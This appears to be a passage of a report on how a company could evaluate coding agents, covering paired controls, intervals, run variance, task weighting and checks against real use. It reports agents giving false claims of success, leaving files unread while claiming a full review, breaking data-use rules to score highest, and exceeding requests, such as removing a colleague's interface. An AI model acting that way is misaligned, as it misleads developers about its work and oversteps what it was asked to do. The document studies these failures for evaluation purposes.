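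*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on 169 of the same tasks, using one model and two configurations of one scaffold. The first configuration kept the whole session in the model's context (the text it can read at once) and stopped when the context was full. The second shortened old tool output and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With a limit of 262,144, they solved 102 and 101. If a report left out the context limit, readers couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

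In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but the companies hosting the models could still change what ran behind those names. Halden should therefore run controls and novel tasks in random order over the same days. If it ran all the controls one week and all the Tarn tasks the next, a change at the host could look like a gap between the two sets.

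Halden also has to decide in advance how to count runs that don't finish. A run that reaches the time limit counts as a failure. If Halden's own server crashes, the result counts as missing, and Halden should repeat the run and report how often this happened.

### Equal budgets or normal settings

Both versions of a pair should have the same limits. Between two different agents, the right limits depend on what Halden wants to know.

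Equal budgets make sense for comparing parts of an agent, such as two models in the same scaffold. But agents given the same amount of one resource can use different amounts of another. Lewis gave both configurations 480 seconds per task at the tight context limit, but one took 6,517 steps in total and the other took 3,280 because it often ran out of context and stopped. The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, two agents using the same model cost $0.08 and $1.86 per run at list prices. Most of the difference came from how much previously processed text the host could reuse at a discount.

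A buyer learns more from testing a product with its normal settings, because developers will mostly use it as it comes. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes a trade-off in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks that runs every model in the same simple scaffold. The shared scaffold makes the models easier to compare, but the results are less informative about the products people use.

Halden is choosing a product, so its main results should come from running each agent at its normal settings, with the same cap on cost per task for all agents. If the best agent cost three times as much to run as the runner-up, Halden could rerun both with equal budgets to see whether the extra spending explains the better results.

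### The interval around a gap

Suppose Halden later expands its Tarn set to 80 pairs by going further back in its version history, and runs each task once:

| | Passes the Tarn task | Fails the Tarn task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the control** | 36 | 20 |
| **Fails the control** | 8 | 16 |

The agent passes 56 controls (70%) and 44 Tarn tasks (55%). Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which it passes only the control, and *c* the number in which it passes only the novel task. Then

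gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (20 − 8) / 80 = 15 points

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The second formula is the large-sample form of one that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two sets of scores on the same questions. Here it gives a margin of 1.96 × √(28 − 1.8) / 80, or about 12.5 points, so the interval runs from 2.5 to 27.5. If Halden treated the two sets as unrelated, the margin would be about 15 points. Pairing the scores narrows the interval because some problems are hard in both languages, and the formula removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

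With 20 pairs in the same proportions, the agent would pass only the control in 5 and only the Tarn task in 2. The gap would still be 15 points, but the interval would be about ±25, from −10 to 40. The pilot is therefore too small to distinguish a 15-point gap from no gap.

The formula is also less reliable with so few pairs. In the earlier example with 20 pairs, the agent passed only the control in 7 and only the Tarn task in 1. The formula gives an interval of about 6 to 54 points, which excludes zero. An exact McNemar test is safer. It treats each of the eight pairs with different results as a coin toss, because the agent would be equally likely to pass either version if unfamiliarity had no effect. Eight tosses split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1 about 7% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. For the 20 to 8 split in the larger set, the figure is 3.6%.

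To plan a larger test, Halden can estimate how many pairs it needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ:

*n* = 7.84 × *v* / δ²

Here *v* is the variance of the differences within pairs, (*b* + *c*) / *n* − gap², and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which sets the false alarm rate at 5% and the chance of detection at 80%. With *v* = 0.35 − 0.0225 = 0.3275 and a gap of 0.15, Halden needs 115 pairs. With 80 pairs, it has about a 65% chance of detecting that gap. With the pilot's 20, it can reliably detect only gaps of about 36 points or more.

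### More tasks or more runs

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word.) Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't help. In two temperature-zero runs of one Django task, the agent's output was identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent wrote that it would "search" for a class in one run and "check" the source code in the other. It went on to run different commands, and solved the task in only one of the runs.

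Running each task several times reduces this kind of variation, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks. With *K* runs of each version, the variance of the gap is

(*T* + *R* / *K*) / *n*

where *T* is how much the true gap varies from one pair to another, and *R* is the variation between runs of the same tasks. More runs shrink only *R* / *K*, while more pairs shrink both terms.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest a realistic value for *R*. Their median standard deviation was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which implies a variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11 per task. A pair has two tasks, so *R* is about 0.22. That leaves about 0.11 of Halden's 0.3275 for *T*:

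| Pairs | Runs of each version | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | ±25 |
| 20 | 4 | 160 | ±18 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±14 |
| 80 | 1 | 160 | ±12.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 640 | ±9 |

Running 20 pairs any number of times would still give a wider interval than running 80 pairs once. Mahmud and colleagues ran each rewritten repository only once for much the same reason. If Halden repeats runs, it should average them within each task before calculating the interval, because treating four runs of 20 pairs as 80 separate pairs would make the result look more precise than it is.

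Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement at their median level of variation. That calculation covers only the randomness between runs on the same 500 tasks, so Halden can't use it to judge whether the better agent would also score higher on a new set of tasks.

Repeated runs are useful for measuring reliability. In one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per run. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against picking the best run after seeing the results, because that would make an agent look better than it normally is.

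Comparing agents on a single task also takes many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. If they had compared averages of three runs each, the weaker pairing would have come out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

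### Tasks from the same repository

The interval of ±12.5 assumes that the 80 pairs are independent. Tasks from the same repository often aren't, because they share conventions, documentation and awkward code. If an agent misunderstands how one project handles prices, it may fail ten tasks for the same reason.

The number of repositories can also give a false impression of variety. *RealSWE* (2026) uses a measure called the effective number of repositories:

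1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of tasks from repository *i*. Ten equally represented repositories count as ten. But according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), Django alone supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. Since 1 / 0.46² is 4.7, that benchmark's 12 repositories count as fewer than five.

Halden keeps nearly all its code in one repository, so it should group tasks by component instead. Suppose its 80 pairs come from eight components, ten from each, with gaps of 50, 40, 30, 10, 0, 0, 0 and −10 points. The average is still 15, but three components account for all of it. Halden can calculate a new interval by resampling whole components:

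1. Draw eight components at random, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all ten pairs from a component each time it is drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) uses this method for tasks that share a source. When it compares two models, it uses the same draws for both, which keeps the comparison paired.

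For Halden, the interval is about ±14. Even that is probably too narrow, because resampling works poorly with only eight groups. Treating the eight component gaps as eight measurements and using the *t*-distribution gives ±18, which is wide enough for the interval to include zero. The evidence for a gap across all of Halden's Tarn code is therefore weaker than it appeared from the first calculation. To narrow the interval, Halden should add tasks from new components rather than more tasks from the same eight.

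Lewis's results show how much grouping can matter. In the comparison where the old configuration solved 43 tasks and the new one solved 72, 34 tasks were solved only by the new configuration and 5 only by the old one. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the tasks were independent. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Lewis compared whole repositories and corrected for multiple tests. But that test counted only whether each repository's results got better or worse, not by how much, so it could easily miss a real improvement.

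### Scores near 0 or 100%

An agent that passes 10% of the controls can have a gap of at most 10 points, even if it fails every novel task. If an agent passes every task, its gap is zero, though harder tasks might have revealed a gap.

The interval formula doesn't work here either. If the agent passes all 20 pairs, *b* and *c* are both zero, so the formula gives ±0, even though an agent that fails 14% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row.

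Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't help to compare agents either. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, leaving 164 that could separate them. Removing tasks of this kind widened the spread of scores among the top 30 from 8.8 points to 18.7. But paired tests still couldn't separate any two neighbouring entries, because the removed tasks had never contributed to the differences between them.

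Partial credit can reveal differences among failed tasks. On FeatureBench, Lewis's two configurations solved 2 and 3 of 183 tasks, but their patches fixed, on average, 10.5% and 19.6% of a task's fail-to-pass tests. Halden could report this average as a secondary measure, but a patch that fixes most of a problem should still count as a failure in the main score.

### Why each axis needs its own result

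Two agents with the same average can have very different weaknesses:

| Axis | Agent A, novel tasks | Agent A, gap | Agent B, novel tasks | Agent B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 55% | 15 | 70% | 5 |
| Build tools | 60% | 15 | 75% | 5 |
| Repository size | 60% | 15 | 70% | 5 |
| Missing tests | 55% | 15 | 70% | 5 |
| Security (joint rate) | 45% | 15 | 5% | 60 |
| Concurrency | 55% | 15 | 40% | 10 |
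| **Average** | **55%** | **15** | **55%** | **15** |

Agent B is better on four axes but almost never writes safe, working code for Halden's permission system. The averages hide this, and weighting the axes by their share of Halden's work would hide it more, since security accounts for only 7% of the changes.

The gap has to appear beside the pass rates, as the concurrency row shows. Agent B has the smaller gap only because it also does poorly on ordinary concurrent code, and Agent A passes more of the novel tasks.

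Testing six axes also creates more chances for a false alarm. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to the smallest ones. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real gap.) Halden's results might look like this:

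| Axis | p-value | Threshold | Evidence of a gap after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.001 | 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083 | Yes |
| Build tools | 0.009 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Language | 0.036 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | No, so stop here |
| The other three | Above 0.1 | Not needed | No |

The 15-point Tarn gap isn't statistically significant after the correction. If Halden had named Tarn as its main question before running anything, it could have tested that gap at 0.05 and corrected only the others. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, applies Holm's method to every comparison, so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

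Choosing the best of several agents also tends to overstate its score, because the winner was probably helped by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and then scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points, and was usually too high. The error can be larger on small benchmarks. On one with 50 tasks, they estimate that the leader's score on the full benchmark was 3.9 points too high. Halden should set some pairs aside and use them to score the agent it chooses.

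### The reporting format

Halden can report each axis in a table like this one for Tarn, with the settings attached:

| | Controls | Tarn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Average cost per run | $1.05 | $1.65 |
| Total cost per passed task | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| False claims of success | 10 of 66 claims (15%) | 22 of 66 claims (33%) |
| Runs that used a forbidden shortcut | 1 | 2 |

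The text below the table should give the gap as 15 points, with an interval of ±12.5 if the pairs are independent and ±18 if the calculation allows for the eight components. It should also say that each task was run only once.

The cost per passed task includes failed runs, because developers pay for those too. In this example, it doubles on Tarn. A report should also list rule violations beside the scores, because runs that break the rules can score highest. In the flight-delay experiment, only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, but those 10 included the seven highest scores.

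False claims can be common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Passing the agent's own tests may also be a poor predictor of passing hidden checks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden checks 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

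## What the scores say about real deployment

Halden's report gives a pass rate and a gap for each axis. The company's managers will probably also want to know how much of its work the agent will get right.

A suite can estimate an agent's average performance on the work it will do, or show where the agent fails. Halden's pilot has the same number of tasks on every axis, which suits it to finding failures. To estimate average performance, Halden has to weight each result by how often that kind of work comes up in deployment.

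### Weighting the results by the work

Suppose Halden's customs team is considering a cheaper agent. The team expects its mix of work to change next year:

| Kind of work | Pass rate | Share now | Contribution now | Share next year | Contribution next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar Python | 80% | 70% | 56 points | 50% | 40 points |
| Changes across the large repository | 55% | 20% | 11 points | 30% | 16.5 points |
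| Tarn | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 20% | 6 points |
| **Overall** | | | **70%** | | **62.5%** |

The plain average of the three pass rates is 55%, which is 15 points lower than the average weighted by the current mix. The shares in that mix can come from past code changes or, once developers use an agent, from their requests to it, as in Trace2Eval.

If Halden had never tested Tarn, the current estimate would lie between 67% and 77%. Next year's range would be twice as wide, from 56.5% to 76.5%, because twice as much of the work would be untested.

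These estimates assume that every change belongs to exactly one row. A Tarn change that also requires a search across the large repository needs its own row and pass rate. The estimates are also accurate only if the test tasks resemble the real work in their row and next year's Tarn work is about as hard as this year's. The calculation counts a ten-minute change and a three-day change equally, so a team that cares more about time saved should weight by hours.

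Even if this agent failed every Tarn task, its overall pass rate would fall only from 70% to 67%.

The best mix of tasks also depends on what Halden wants to learn. Suppose it can afford 240 tasks for this team:

| Split (familiar / large repository / Tarn) | Margin on the overall rate | Margin on the Tarn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 80 / 80 | ±6.6 points | ±10 points |
| 158 / 56 / 26 | ±5.4 points | ±18 points |

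The uneven split gives the most precise overall estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the familiar work that makes up 70% of the total. But it leaves Halden knowing much less about Tarn.

### Do familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones?

Halden could save a lot of effort if an agent's score on familiar work predicted its score on unfamiliar work. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that this often works for programs that classify images. In one experiment, they tested 1,060 models on photographs like those the models had trained on, and on a newer set that other researchers had collected in a similar way. A straight line fitted to the rescaled scores explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the newer set. Models were less accurate on the newer photographs, but their scores on the familiar ones predicted by how much.

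The same paper reports an exception. Some models trained to recognise tumours in tissue samples were right about 95% of the time on familiar samples, but their accuracy on samples from another hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Later work found that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher scores on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point out that choosing a model by its score on familiar data would then miss the best one for unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

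There is less reason to expect coding agents to follow a single line. Most of the image models in each comparison had learned from the same data, while different developers train coding models on different data. Miller and colleagues found that, on wildlife photographs, models that had first trained on another large image collection followed a different line from those that hadn't.

The coding results earlier in this report fit that concern. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B were within two points of each other in Python and 60 points apart in Rust. Across the six agents tested on esoteric languages, average scores on those languages had a correlation of about 0.7 with scores on SWE-bench Verified. With so few agents, the true correlation could be close to zero or close to 1.

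Scores on familiar benchmarks are least useful for choosing between the best agents, because the best agents have such similar scores. In the SWE-bench Verified results that Liu and colleagues studied, the top two entries each solved 396 tasks, and six others were within 14 tasks of them.

A method from image classification can sometimes show, without needing the correct answers, that scores on familiar data no longer predict scores on unfamiliar data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that how often two models agree on unfamiliar data tends to be linearly related to how often they agree on familiar data when the same is true of their accuracy, and not otherwise. The method would be harder to apply to code, because two correct patches can look quite different. Halden would have to compare what the patched programs do, for example by pricing the same 10,000 shipments with each.

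### When the workspace changes during a task

None of Halden's six axes covers a change that a colleague makes while the agent is still working. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-task changes with 120 scenarios built on existing benchmark tasks. The researchers let an agent work for a while, saved its state and resumed from it twice. One continuation ran unchanged, while the other introduced a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, a new requirement or a tool that now worked differently. Both started from the same files and history, so the unchanged one served as a matched control.

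All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. In the cases where GPT-6 Astra succeeded without a change, it succeeded with the change only 30% of the time.

Across the 17 systems, the correlation between scores with and without a change is about 0.97, so here the unchanged score predicts the changed one very well. This is partly because both scores come from the same tasks and the same saved states. The correlation also depends on the wide range of systems, whose unchanged scores ran from 11% to 67%. Five of them scored between 19.4% and 20.5% without a change and between 5.3% and 8.0% with one, so the unchanged score would be little help to a buyer choosing among those five.

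The average drop also hides large differences between types of change. Kimi-K3 got credit in 63.5% of cases where a user had edited the code. But when a tool or login session changed, or when the agent's evidence went out of date, no system got any credit. (A system got credit if it succeeded in both continuations or had finished the task before the change.)

Some of the drop may come from stricter grading, because the changed continuations had to pass extra checks, including whether the agent had looked at up-to-date evidence. In one scikit-learn task, the agent's patch passed the original task's checks but failed overall, partly because the agent hadn't looked at that evidence again after its last edit. A developer might not mind that, but a Django case is more worrying. The agent at first used a new interface that a colleague had added to the code, but later removed it, and all 39 original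 tests still passed.

Halden could run a small version of this test by saving the agent's state halfway through ten of its tasks and merging a colleague's real change into one copy of each. It could also try restarting the conversation after a change. In another experiment with five systems, Huang and colleagues told the agent about the change, let it refresh its view of the project and removed the earlier conversation. Together, the three steps raised the share of cases that earned credit by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the earlier conversation helped most for four of the five systems. Raising the token limit from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

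### Failures in real sessions

Developers also complain about things that hidden tests don't measure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

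An episode can have more than one type of failure. The last column is an inference from the descriptions of each type:

| Failure | Share of episodes | Would hidden tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Rarely |
| Misreading the request | 27.0% | Often, if they test the intended behaviour |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | No |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Usually |
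| Misdiagnosing the problem | 11.6% | Usually, because the fix doesn't work |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Only if the extra work breaks something |
| Running faulty commands | 2.9% | Only if they affect the final patch |

Some of these failures also appear in benchmarks. In DeployBench, agents stopped and reported success in 60 failed runs. In SWE-Shift, the agent removed a colleague's interface without being asked. But benchmarks rarely include instructions about how to do the work, so they are unlikely to reveal the most common failure in the table. In one real session, for example, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

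Halden can add instructions like "change only this file" or "don't add any packages" to some of its tasks and check automatically whether the agent followed them. It should put the same instructions in the matched controls.

These percentages describe complaints, so Halden can't use them as failure rates. A developer who quietly fixes a small bug leaves no complaint, so faulty code probably looks rarer than it is. The sessions also come from developers who made their logs public, and private company work may differ.

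In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, and the agent did damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. But in 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes where the log recorded how the problem was resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. The low rate of serious damage may therefore depend on someone watching. If Halden plans to let agents work unattended overnight, these sessions are a poor guide to the risk.

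The number of episodes per developer message fell over time, but a larger share of them involved broken instructions or inaccurate reports. Hidden tests could therefore show steady progress while missing a growing share of the problems that still annoy developers.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly compares tests with human judgement. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches, all merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

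To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

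The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after review. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches.

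Halden can measure the same difference by having reviewers judge a mix of the agent's patches and old patches from Halden's developers. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of the agent's patches that pass the hidden tests, and 80% of their colleagues' old patches. The adjusted acceptance rate is 60 / 80 = 75%. If the customs team's agent passes the tests on 70% of the work, about 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of its work would be acceptable. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether a person or an agent wrote it. Acceptance may differ by axis, and could be lower for Tarn if the agent generates its files with a script.

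### Choosing which patches to check

Reviewing every patch takes time, so Halden might want to use signals from the model to decide which ones to review closely. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested whether such signals still work in a different programming language. Two open-weight models wrote short programs and judged whether each was correct.

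The simplest signal was the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes". Another was a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise correct programs from the model's internal activity. The table shows the chance that each signal ranks a random correct program above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
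|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The probe was clearly better in the language it was trained on, but it lost most or all of that advantage in a new one. A more selective probe for judging whether the model's own verdict was right held up better in a new language with Qwen3-Coder-30B, but not with gpt-oss-20b. No signal for judging the verdict carried over reliably from one benchmark to another.

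The signals largely detected how hard the problem was. Given a correct and a wrong program for the same problem, they ranked the correct one higher only 58 to 64% of the time in a new language. Halden could perhaps use them to decide which requests need extra review, but they would be a poor way to choose between two patches. The new languages were Python, C++ and Java, which were absent from the probe's training data but certainly not from the models'. Tarn would be absent from both. Campos and colleagues also tested short programs rather than agents working in a repository.

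### Checking the suite against real use

Many companies don't know whether their own evaluations work. When Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. Halden can find out how well its suite predicts real results in four steps:

1. Before developers start using the agent, write down a predicted pass rate for each kind of work.
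2. Log a random sample of real requests, with the kind of work, the agent's settings and the result of its first patch.
3. Compare the predicted and real pass rates for each kind of work.
4. Where they differ, find out why, and add tasks if the suite is missing something.

Success has to mean the same thing in the log as in the suite. If the suite counts patches that pass hidden tests and the log counts merged patches, the real results will probably look worse even if the suite is accurate. Halden can ask developers to write tests for the sampled requests before they see the agent's patches, and record the review decision separately. Halden should also keep requests that never led to a merged change, which Harvest left out.

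Developers will soon learn what the agent is bad at and stop giving it that work. Suppose it could handle 30 of 100 Tarn requests, but developers give it only the easiest 40 and it gets 24 of those right. The pass rate in the log would be 60%, when the rate for all Tarn work is 30%. To avoid this, Halden can sample requests before anyone decides who will do the work, and give the agent a copy of each one.

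After six months, the customs team's results might look like this:

| Kind of work | Predicted | Real requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar Python | 80% | 166 of 210 (79%) |
| Changes across the large repository | 55% | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Tarn | 30% | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| **Overall** | **70%** | **201 of 300 (67%)** |

The prediction was three points too high overall but 20 points too high for Tarn. If the Tarn prediction came from 80 test tasks, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is roughly ±15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The true margin is probably wider, because results from the same repository tend to be related. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions had a failure if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise.

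Halden should rule out simpler explanations, such as incorrect weighting, before adding new Tarn tasks. Half of its Tarn tasks are near and half are far. If the agent passed 50% of the near tasks and 10% of the far ones, its average would be 30%. But if nearly all the team's real requests were like the far tasks, it would pass only about 10% of them. The suite's pass rates for near and far tasks would both be accurate, and only their weights in the average would be wrong.

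A change of scaffold or a technical fault could also explain the difference. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Explyt, which sells a coding agent. Kimi K2.6 came last, mainly because the service hosting the model had trouble passing on its tool commands. Adding harder tasks wouldn't have helped explain that result.

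If none of these explains the difference, Halden should read the 27 failed Tarn requests. Perhaps many of them rename a price that other teams' files also use, and the suite has no such task. AgentLens uses a similar method to find gaps. Its developers grouped summaries of real conversations by language, technology and type of task, then wrote new tasks for the large groups that the benchmark didn't cover. They also run the benchmark every night to catch changes that make their own agent worse.

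The new tasks should come from all requests of the missing type, including those the agent handled well. If Halden added only the 27 failures, comparisons with other agents would be biased against the current one. Halden should also keep these tasks out of the random sample it uses to estimate average performance. Otherwise, each round of additions would lower the estimate even if the agent and the work stayed the same.
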